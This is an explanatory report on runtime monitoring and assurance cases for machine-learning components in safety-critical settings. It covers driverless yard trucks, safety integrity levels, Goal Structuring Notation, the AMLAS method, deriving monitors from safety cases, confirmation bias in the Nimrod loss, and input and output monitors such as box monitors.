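# Runtime monitoring and assurance cases for machine learning in safety-critical industry

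## What is monitored, and what an assurance case is

Runtime monitoring means watching a system as it runs and raising a signal when it violates a stated condition. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. The nuclear, offshore and railway industries used both long before machine learning. Both now matter for machine learning because models trained on examples steer vehicles, interpret images for aircraft and control industrial plant, and a wrong output can injure someone.

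One such machine is a driverless truck that moves trailers around a freight yard where drivers, mechanics and dock workers also walk. A camera model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks the people in each image, and the truck brakes when someone is in its path. The American company Outrider makes a truck of this general kind. It told the trade press that the truck has 14 safety mechanisms, including duplicate hazard detection, health monitoring and an automatic stop, which by the company's own count cover more than 200,000 hazards, according to Food Logistics' *Outrider Builds Safety System for Driverless Yard Operations*. The certification body TÜV SÜD found the company's approach in line with its own framework for autonomous vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*. That finding is about the company's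 method and does not show how the trucks perform over years of work.

Suppose assessors approve a truck like this in spring, after good trials. In summer a worker crosses the yard behind a sheet of plywood, and the picture resembles nothing in the training data. Soot and scratches slowly dull the lens. The site manager installs floodlights that throw hard shadows, and a contractor stacks containers beside a crossing. The supplier sends a retrained model that performs better on average but worse on people who crouch. Workers who have seen the truck stop for them every day for six months begin to step out in front of it. Throughout, the computer reports no fault, the camera delivers pictures and the truck keeps driving.

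### Hazard, risk and safety functions

A hazard is a possible source of harm, here a heavy vehicle moving among people on foot. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A safety function is an action that a control system must perform to keep a risk acceptable. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) illustrates this in a guide to IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, with a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis shows that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable that action must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

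Engineers express the required dependability as a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 (lowest) to 4. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists separate failure ranges for functions that act only on demand and functions that work continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure when called on | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
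| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The yard truck checks for people continuously, so the hourly column applies. *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), calls for at least SIL 2, or performance level d, a comparable grade in a machinery standard, for the part of the control system that plans a vehicle's motion. SIL 2 means an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of nonstop driving, which is far longer than any yard trial.

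The insurers also want the truck slow enough to stop before it touches anyone, even if that person is moving. A truck travelling at 10 km/h might need half a second to process an image and apply the brakes, then slow by 2 metres per second every second. It would stop 1.9 seconds after a person appears, having travelled 3.3 metres. Someone walking towards it at 6 km/h, the typical pace in the guidance, would cover nearly the same distance in that time. The detector would therefore have to report that person from at least 6.5 metres away.

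That figure holds for one speed and one set of brakes on a dry surface. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as the place, weather, speed and load. Fog and ice can take a truck outside its ODD. Under the DGUV guidance, the truck must detect such conditions or be told about them, and if neither is possible, the site has to slow the vehicles or shut them down. A truck that exceeds its limits must automatically go to a safe state, in which all dangerous movement has stopped. Stopping is the simplest example of a fallback, which is a safe state, simpler controller or human action that takes over when the model cannot be trusted.

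### Why a learned model is hard to assure

A conventional obstacle sensor can have a specification in centimetres. The insurers' list of obstacles gives an upright person as 24.5 by 153.5 cm and a person lying down as 24.5 by 39.5 cm, measurements that only 5 per cent of adult women fall below. An engineer can build a test object of that size and check that a laser scanner detects it. The list gives no dimensions for a child, but that gap is visible and someone can fill it with measurements. No such measurements exist for what a person looks like to a camera.

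Conventional software assurance depends on specifications of the first sort. Goodloe, a NASA researcher, describes how it works in civil aviation in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers refine the requirements until they state precisely which output is right for a given input, and they trace each stage of the design back to those requirements. They then test the software. For the most critical software, the tests must drive every decision in the code, and every condition within it, to each possible outcome. But the only specification for a learned image classifier is a large set of examples. The obvious substitute for code coverage is to choose test images until every neuron has been active at least once. This is easy to achieve and, in Goodloe's judgement, means little.

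Adelard, a British consultancy, studied the problem for the UK's nuclear regulator. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) argues that if someone could write down the correct output for every input, an ordinary program could probably do the job. In practice, the training data therefore become the specification, and the model follows them even where they differ from what the designers meant. This also makes faults harder to repair. A programmer can correct a faulty line and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model to recognise crouching workers changes its behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well, so every test has to be run again.

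Nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights which images it will get wrong. Testing is also limited, because the output can change sharply between two nearly identical images, so good results on both are weak evidence about a third that lies between them. The consultancy Adelard doubts that any amount of testing could bring a typical learned component, taken alone, up to the confidence engineers expect of conventional software. It advises basing the argument on the whole system around the component. This advice assumes that the model stays fixed in operation, because showing that every possible change in a continuously learning model is safe would in most cases be infeasible.

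The missing specification also limits monitors. Goodloe points out that a runtime check can establish whether an aircraft has stayed inside a defined boundary, because the boundary is exact, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. On the yard truck, a monitor can test speed, position, brake response and image brightness, but it cannot directly test whether the model has overlooked a person. A device that could do so reliably would be a better detector than the model. The German insurers want manufacturers to prefer a classic solution where one exists, and they want the vehicle to check an AI system's decisions for plausibility, for instance against a redundant channel such as a second kind of sensor.

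### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an assurance case as an argument that uses evidence to justify a claim about a system. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops before it touches a person". Evidence is anything that establishes a relevant fact, such as test results, a design analysis or operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the main claim, usually through smaller claims.

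*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes the international standard on assurance, which calls an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A safety case can therefore become unsound without any change to its text. Stroud, who works at Adelard, explains assurance using the annual roadworthiness test of a British car. The car in his slides passed in April 2025 with no defects listed. A year and nearly 5,700 miles later it passed again, but the tester noted a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp. The first certificate was correct on the day of the test, but the driver could not have learned from it when the nail went in.

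Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the symbols. An invented fragment for the yard truck needs five of them:

- G1, a goal, in a rectangle at the top: "The truck stops before it touches a person."
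- C1, a context, beside G1: "This yard, up to 10 km/h, people on foot at walking pace, no fog or ice."
- A1, an assumption, in an oval marked A, also beside G1: "Once the detector reports a person, the truck stops within 3.5 metres."
- G2, a second goal, in a rectangle below G1: "The detector reports every person in the truck's path from 8 metres or more."
- Sn1, a solution, in a circle below G2: "Report of the March detection trials."

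Lines with solid arrowheads, from G1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1, show that the lower element supports the upper. Lines with hollow arrowheads, from G1 to C1 and A1, show that G1 holds only in that context and on that assumption. In GSN, a goal is a claim and a solution is a reference to evidence. GSN also has a parallelogram, called a strategy, that explains how several lower goals together support a higher one. An author would add one here to replace the assumption about braking with a second goal that has its own evidence.

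SCSC states that drawing an argument this way does not make it true. The drawing does help a critic find the weak places quickly. Here, G2 contains the word "every", and no set of trials could establish a claim that broad. The fragment also shows where the events of the summer would weaken the argument. The containers beside the crossing can hide a person until the truck is closer than 8 metres, which makes G2 false. The model has been retrained, so Sn1 describes a detector that the truck no longer uses. In winter, ice would take the truck outside C1, and worn brakes could make A1 false in any season.

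Companies as well as regulators read these documents. RH Sheppard, which makes steering systems for trucks, approved one of its systems for Outrider's vehicle after a development and validation programme and an extensive review of Outrider's safety case, RH Sheppard's engineering director told Robotics and Automation News (2025).

### From nuclear plants to driverless vehicles

Britain developed the safety case largely in response to disasters. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites, and licence holders had to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. Most other industries still followed detailed rules that legislators had added after successive accidents over about two centuries and that, as Stroud recounts, lagged behind new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a general goal and left the means open, so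 companies needed a way to show they had met it. In 1988 fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Following Lord Cullen's inquiry, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as was reasonably practicable. Railway operators came under a similar duty in 1994, as the government privatised the network. UL 4600, an American standard of 2020, applied the approach to driverless vehicles. It helps an assessor judge whether a vehicle's safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

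Makers of factory machinery largely missed this development, according to *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from two German federal agencies and a Fraunhofer institute. The main machinery safety standards do not provide for safety cases, and the researchers found no detailed published example of one for AI in a machine. A yard truck can fall under either machinery law or motor vehicle law, so its maker may come from an industry that does not usually write safety cases. The researchers see a consensus among safety specialists that safety cases are the best available approach for AI, but concede that the empirical evidence for their value is weak because good experiments are laborious and expensive. The consensus is a professional judgement, since nobody has measured how many accidents safety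 cases prevent.

The older industries could also rely on a full specification, which a learned model lacks. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the classical pattern, in which engineers build to a precise specification, analyse the hazards and validate the result. After that, the justification hardly changes until the next redesign or certification. Their criticism mainly concerns generative models, which can reveal unexpected abilities after release. A frozen person detector is more predictable, since the same picture always produces the same output. But the yard around it keeps changing, and without a full specification nobody can work out in advance which changes matter.

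### Milliseconds, weeks and years

*Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes how researchers have responded by treating the assurance case as a working model of the system that people consult both before and during operation. For the yard truck, a monitor observes the truck and its surroundings. When the monitor raises an alarm, the truck usually slows or stops. An on-board recorder stores the images, alarms and commands. Analysts use those records to measure how often the detector misses people and how often the truck stops unnecessarily. Engineers then revise the argument where the measurements contradict it, and the supplier and the yard operator are responsible for the result.

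Observing and reacting happen within milliseconds. At 10 km/h the truck moves 28 cm in a tenth of a second, so a machine has to make the decision, following rules that people set beforehand.

Soot on the lens or a new habit among the workers takes weeks to show. An analyst can see these changes only in proportions calculated over many images, for example when the detector starts to find people later at dusk than it did in spring.

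Rare failures take years to count. SIL 2 permits an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Fifty trucks working sixteen hours a day, 300 days a year, accumulate 240,000 hours annually, so they need more than four years to reach a million. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the detection model several times, and much of the driving will be evidence about models the trucks no longer use.

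## Deriving monitoring requirements from the assurance case

In the invented argument for the yard truck, stacked containers, ice, worn brakes and a retrained model each made some statement false or out of date. An engineer can look for such events before the truck enters service by going through the argument and asking what could later make each statement false. The answers form a list of things to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) write in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that existing approaches often start from whatever data are available, or rely on engineering judgement alone. An assessor has no way to check whether a list made that way is missing something.

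### The six stages of AMLAS

The search starts from an assurance case. For learned components, the University of York has developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages that run alongside development. At each stage, engineers produce documents, data or test results and use them to complete an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks. The completed patterns together form a safety case for the component.

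| Stage | What engineers produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the component must meet in its system and environment |
| 2. Requirements | Equivalent requirements in terms that suit a model, such as a minimum score, with evidence that they keep the original meaning |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, and a log of how the team made them |
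| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept apart from development, and mathematical proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about hardware, sensors and inputs, and tests on the final hardware |

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a camera model that finds stop signs for a driverless car. They begin with the number of signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. From this and the number of signs on such a route, they work out an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times, so they convert that chance into a requirement for single pictures. The model must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the pictures taken within 80 metres of it. It must report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1 per cent of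 pictures and place each real sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car approaching at a steady 36 km/h, with a camera that takes ten pictures a second, would photograph the sign 80 times over those 80 metres. The detector could miss it in four of those pictures and still meet the 95 per cent requirement. At the same rate, a 1 per cent chance of a false sign in each picture would mean one every ten seconds on average, so the braking software has to wait for several detections in a row. Waiting works if the errors are scattered. But if engineers average the 95 per cent over all signs, a detector could pass by finding nineteen out of twenty signs every time and never finding the twentieth, which is half hidden in a hedge. The requirement therefore depends on a prediction about how errors will cluster on real roads.

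In the second stage the team replaces the three requirements with one score, mean average precision. It combines how many real signs the model finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well the boxes it draws overlap the true ones. The example sets a minimum of 0.90. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee 95 per cent detection or an error below 1.2 metres, so the engineers have to demonstrate both from the development images. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance.

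The model must also maintain its performance in bad conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include images of every combination that can occur. The team in the example has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It also has pictures taken in Germany with a different camera, but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes the German signs and argues that the two cameras perform alike.

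If several trained models pass the internal tests, the team chooses the one that best balances missed signs against false ones. The team then verifies that model on other images, chosen for hard cases such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The engineers also measure how much fog the model tolerates. In an illustrative plot, its score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. They can then argue that the model is robust, provided that the car will not normally meet thicker fog. The car's small computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer.

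The top claim of the finished argument is that the detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. One branch supports this claim with the requirements, data, training and verification, and the other with deployment. Some claims concern the past, for example that the people who labelled the images were trained. Many others are predictions, for example that the car will not approach a sign faster than the engineers assumed and that its brakes will perform at least as well as they assumed. Other predictions are that British roads will look like those in the images, that fog will stay below the tested level, and that nobody will replace the camera with one that behaves differently.

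The deployment branch includes a claim that a process will deal acceptably with violated assumptions throughout the system's life. Paterson and colleagues divide the necessary monitoring into online checks of the component's performance and offline checks of whether the requirements still fit. The offline checks were useful for an AI system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. A hazard that the original analysis had missed emerged during deployment, when the model could correctly report cancer yet mark too little of the affected tissue. They say it is still an open question how to develop monitors that keep the requirements and test evidence valid.

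### From a claim to a monitor

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy offer a procedure for deriving monitoring requirements from an assurance case. It uses a dialectic argument, which records objections to a claim as well as support for it. An operational dialectic argument contains the objections that could become true once the system is in service. Their example is the object detector of a driverless car. The safety case claims that the detector meets a particular safety requirement. The support for this claim includes test results, arguments that the test cases were sufficient and that the test platform resembled the real car, and evidence about the detector's design and development.

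The engineer takes one claim at a time, asks what foreseeable event in service could defeat it, and records the answer as a challenge claim, a statement that would undermine the safety case if it were true. For the claim that the detector meets its requirement, the challenge claim is that the "observed performance in operation does not satisfy" the requirement. This challenge is hypothetical before deployment, so the engineer also names the counter-evidence that would show it to be true, in this case measurements of the detector's performance on the road.

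Each item of counter-evidence then needs a monitor, a criterion and a trigger. The monitor supplies the information, in this example the number of pedestrians that detectors miss across the whole fleet. The criterion is the measure engineers use to judge that information, here misses per 1,000 miles. The trigger is the value at which they must respond, set at 10 per cent above the rate in the tests. The detector did much better in the tests than required, so engineers get an early warning while it is still within the requirement.

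This monitor is harder to build than it sounds. A detector cannot report the pedestrians it misses, so somebody has to find them by other means, such as a second sensor, incident reports or a review of recorded images. Chance can also set off the trigger. If the tests showed one miss per 1,000 miles and nothing has changed since, about a quarter of all 1,000-mile periods would still contain two or more misses, enough to cause a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm would fall to about one in seven over 100,000 miles and about one in a thousand over a million miles. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give 1,000 miles as the set period, which would suit only a detector that misses people far more often than once per 1,000 miles.

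Changes to the vehicle require a different kind of monitor. The safety case claims that the test platform was sufficiently like the car on the road. If a workshop fits a new camera or processor, that claim may no longer hold, and the old test results may not apply to the modified car. The counter-evidence is a vehicle change report, and the trigger is the notice that someone has modified the platform. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such a report as a runtime monitor, just like a sensor, because it shows the operator that a claim may have failed. Like a sensor, it can also fail, for example when a mechanic replaces a camera without filing a report.

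They list nine items of counter-evidence for the detector. Lidar, in the last row, is a laser scanner that measures distance.

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in operation | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Observations of the operating context | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images outside the range of the test data |
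| Vehicle change reports | Changes to sensors, processors and other hardware | Possible effect on software performance | Notice of a modification |
| Software bug reports | Software errors that appear in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of such an error |
| Incident reports | Reports from vehicle operators | Connection with object detection | Notice of a possibly hazardous incident |
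| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than 6 months |
| Camera measurements | Gradual shift in the images | Rate of shift | Faster than the design assumes |
| Software update | Version in use | Change to the detection software | Unapproved version running |
| Lidar error status | Condition of the lidar | Availability | No output to the detector |

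Several rows depend on workshops, drivers and software suppliers passing information to whoever maintains the safety case, and need no image analysis. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore want a named organisation to collect this information, and note that for cars this could involve manufacturers, fleet owners, independent garages and private owners. A safety performance indicator, the kind of metric that UL 4600 recommends, could fill the first row, but the term would be an odd description of the third.

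The same steps work for the yard truck. One assumption in its argument is that the truck stops within 3.5 metres of detecting a person, and the calculated distance from 10 km/h is 3.3 metres. The challenge claim is that the truck needs more than 3.5 metres. The truck's log can supply the distance for every stop from that speed, and a trigger at 3.4 metres would reveal worn brakes while the assumption still held. One useful monitor for the claim that the detector reports everyone from at least 8 metres away is a rule that nobody may stack containers beside a crossing without telling the site's safety manager.

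A trigger starts an investigation. If the fleet misses more pedestrians than expected, the test evidence may be wrong, the cars may be driving in conditions that nobody anticipated, or the engineers may have set the threshold badly. The problem may affect only one region. Engineers trace which claims in the safety case it affects, then either record why the case still holds, for instance because other sensors detected the same pedestrians, or take action. They can lower the speed limit, keep the cars out of certain places or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. They must also update the safety case to match any restriction.

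### What engineers find hard to specify

The table looks tidy because its creators could choose their own example. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), a study from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, reports the difficulties practitioners face in this work. The researchers interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most worked for five companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industrial experience. Thirteen researchers from industry and universities, including three of the interviewees, then discussed the themes in a workshop. The study identified 17 difficulties in six groups.

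Training data came up repeatedly. One engineer had been told to collect images in varying weather but did not know what that meant in practice. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Some teams chose data by unwritten habits. These gaps also affect monitors, because a trigger such as "images outside the range of the test data" has no meaning until someone defines the range. AMLAS would give these engineers a place to write such requirements, but it would not supply the numbers. Paterson and colleagues' open questions include how to choose precise metrics and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

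Five interviewees struggled to define metrics and limits for runtime checks. Many models report a confidence score with each output, but the engineers could not say how that score related to the chance of an error. Four described the model as a black box whose possible failures they could not analyse, in one case because the supplier refused to reveal the details. Engineers who cannot analyse a model can still count its failures on the road, but they have little basis for predicting which ones to look for.

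Monitors also use computing power and time that the model needs on the small computers in cars. One interviewee reported that when a second check had to confirm each detection, the system recognised fewer real objects. Another objected to the common practice of making no safety claim for the model and relying on the monitor alone: "so the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead". Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which could allow a simpler and faster monitor. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind the study, adds that people in the field do not agree on what "runtime" means.

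Ten interviews can show that these difficulties exist but not how common they are, and the researchers relied on contacts at the companies to suggest suitable people. But the complaints are specific, and several concern the measurable criterion and the threshold for action that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask engineers to write down.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Confirmation bias in an assurance case can weaken any monitoring plan derived from it. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect support for that conclusion and overlook other evidence. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this criticism in several papers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises it along with two of her other complaints: that companies write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer improve the design, and that they treat it as paperwork.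 Writing the case late makes the bias worse, because by then everyone is under pressure to approve the product. If the writers overlook a hazard, the case will contain no claim about it, and an engineer who goes through the claims one by one will probably never specify a monitor for it.

Even supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) rejects some objections, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but calls this risk credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

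The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Design changes between about 1969 and 1989 had created this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had compiled a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

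The Review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how that work went wrong. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard carried both labels. The ministry's team later classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, which was supposed to be the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

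Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different conclusions from the loss of the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a paperwork culture, in which people write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. The Nimrod Review, however, also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave recommended better safety cases, renamed "Risk Cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), described a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, and advised organisations to keep asking "What if?" and "Can you prove it?".

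Hawkins tries to make such questions compulsory. Each time the writers of a safety case add a level to the argument, they must look for serious challenges to it before continuing. They can answer a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in the evidence, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or requiring a monitor. His example is an insulin pump whose list of hazards contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the writers add allergic reaction as a fourth hazard, with a claim about it. They also specify a procedure for reporting hazards that appear only once patients use the pump. People who did not write the safety case then review it for challenges the writers missed.

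A written challenge could have helped with the Nimrod. In November 2004 a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, and the Review calls that event a missed "wake up call". If the safety case had contained the challenge claim that these ducts fail in service, with a duct failure report as the trigger, the rupture would have forced someone to reconsider the fire hazard 22 months before XV230 was lost. This is easy to see in hindsight, but authors convinced that the aircraft was safe might never have written the challenge, or might have recorded a weak reason for dismissing it when the trigger came. Independent reviewers could catch both mistakes, provided they read the documents.

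After the accident, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military aviation. The authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that safety cases were still too often stores of evidence with no clear argument connecting that evidence to the claim of safety. In its audits, the authority found that people poorly understood how to develop and use a sound safety case.

There is no direct evidence that explicit challenges reduce confirmation bias. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified pump and leaves trials by independent developers to future work. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also plan case studies by independent engineers, and have not yet observed whether the monitors they derive work well in operation. The evidence for safety cases in general is also weak. Habli and colleagues found that it consists largely of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of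 individual projects.

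## Checking individual inputs and outputs

The camera model on a yard truck gives an answer for every picture, including pictures it handles badly. A monitor has to use indirect signs to determine whether that answer can be used for braking and steering. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the signs they use. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares operating conditions, such as position and speed, with the limits of the design. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the picture resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks what the model has computed from the picture for signs of a wrong answer.

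The researchers, from French research institutes and the electronics company Thales, tried one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. A landing system could use the runway's location in the picture to calculate the aircraft's position.

### Limits on position and attitude

Six numbers describe where the landing aircraft is and how it is tilted. The ODD gives each of them a range.

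| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The monitor compares each number with its range and rejects the picture if any number is out of range. An aircraft 2 nautical miles out with 12 degrees of roll fails the check, even if the runway is clearly visible. Engineers can verify rules this simple with conventional methods.

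The written ODD also requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The images came with no weather data, so the monitor checks only the six numbers and would accept a foggy image. It also accepts every mistake the model makes within the limits.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center flew a similar monitor on a drone, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) report in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The drone used a downward-facing camera to detect mannequins, which stood in for people on an air taxi's landing pad. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of the vertical. The monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the elevation on a terrain map from the satellite navigation altitude.

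The team labelled 587 images from the flights by hand. Across all of them, the detector found 51 per cent of the mannequins (its recall), and 74 per cent of its reports were correct (its precision). On the images inside the ODD, recall rose to 87 per cent and precision to 96 per cent. The size of this gain depends on the flight plan, because the team deliberately flew at 10 or 80 metres on some flights and tilted the camera by 45 degrees on others.

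### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

Torens and colleagues also monitored the pictures themselves. After interviewing experts on machine perception, they chose four properties and scaled each to lie between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255.
- Entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8. A uniformly grey picture scores 0, and low contrast gives a low score.
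- The edge value is the share of pixels that reach at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which picks out abrupt changes in brightness.

The designers calculate the four values for every training image and fit a curve to each set of values. They set limits at the extremes, for example so that only 1 per cent of the training images fall outside them. In the runway experiment, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its limits. If the four values varied independently and each value's limits excluded 1 per cent of ordinary images, the monitor would reject about 4 per cent of them.

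Separate limits on each property do not catch unusual combinations. An image's brightness and colourfulness may each be within the normal range even though no training image was both that bright and that colourful. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average of the training data, accounting for how the properties vary together.

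For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge value never rose above 0.01, while on the flights within the ODD it never fell below 0.1. Any limit between those values would have separated the blurred pictures from the clear ones. The same check would suit the yard truck, whose lens slowly gathers soot and scratches. It would not help with the worker who crosses the yard behind a sheet of plywood, because one unusual figure hardly changes the picture's average brightness or number of edges.

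### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The model might recognise the worker behind the plywood anyway, and it might overlook somebody who walks normally in good light. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch wrong answers, and that unfamiliar inputs are a poor substitute target. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

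D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input x for which the model's answer f(x) matches the true answer Ω(x), and rejects all others. The set of accepted inputs is specific to the model, so retraining changes it. The usual tests of out-of-distribution detectors, however, do not take into account which model the detector protects.

It is also unclear where the training distribution ends. One network in the study classified 93.7 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. When the researchers brightened the photographs in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 per cent. They see no obvious step at which the photographs leave the training distribution. Rejecting all the photographs at the first step would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

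The main experiment tested how safe a model would be with a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers simulated this detector using labels that showed which test images they had taken from elsewhere or altered. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Some sets showed kinds of object the model had never learned, some were blurred, brightened or coarsened, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made errors on familiar images. The detector missed more with altered and attacked images, and it rejected many altered images that the model had classified correctly.

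The exact percentages depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, which the experimenters chose. The central result holds regardless of the mix, because a detector that accepts every familiar image must let through every error made on those images. The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors, so a buyer who compares products by how well they spot unfamiliar images may pick the wrong one.

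Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-model-scope" for two ways of scoring a monitor. Dario and colleagues also use the terms to classify monitors by the data they use. Many methods introduced as out-of-distribution detectors use values from inside the model, so the runway study classifies them as out-of-model-scope monitors. Unusual internal values can come from an unusual image or from an error in processing an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish between these causes.

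### Boxes around correct detections

A neural network converts a picture into successive lists of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. A box monitor records the range of these numbers in cases where the answer was right. For the runway detector, designers build and use it as follows:

1. They run the trained detector on the training images and record the features of every detection in the last layer before the output.
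2. They discard the detections that were wrong.
3. They divide the remaining lists of features into clusters of similar ones.
4. For each cluster they note the smallest and largest value of every feature. These ranges form a box.
5. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection if all its features lie inside at least one box, and otherwise rejects it.

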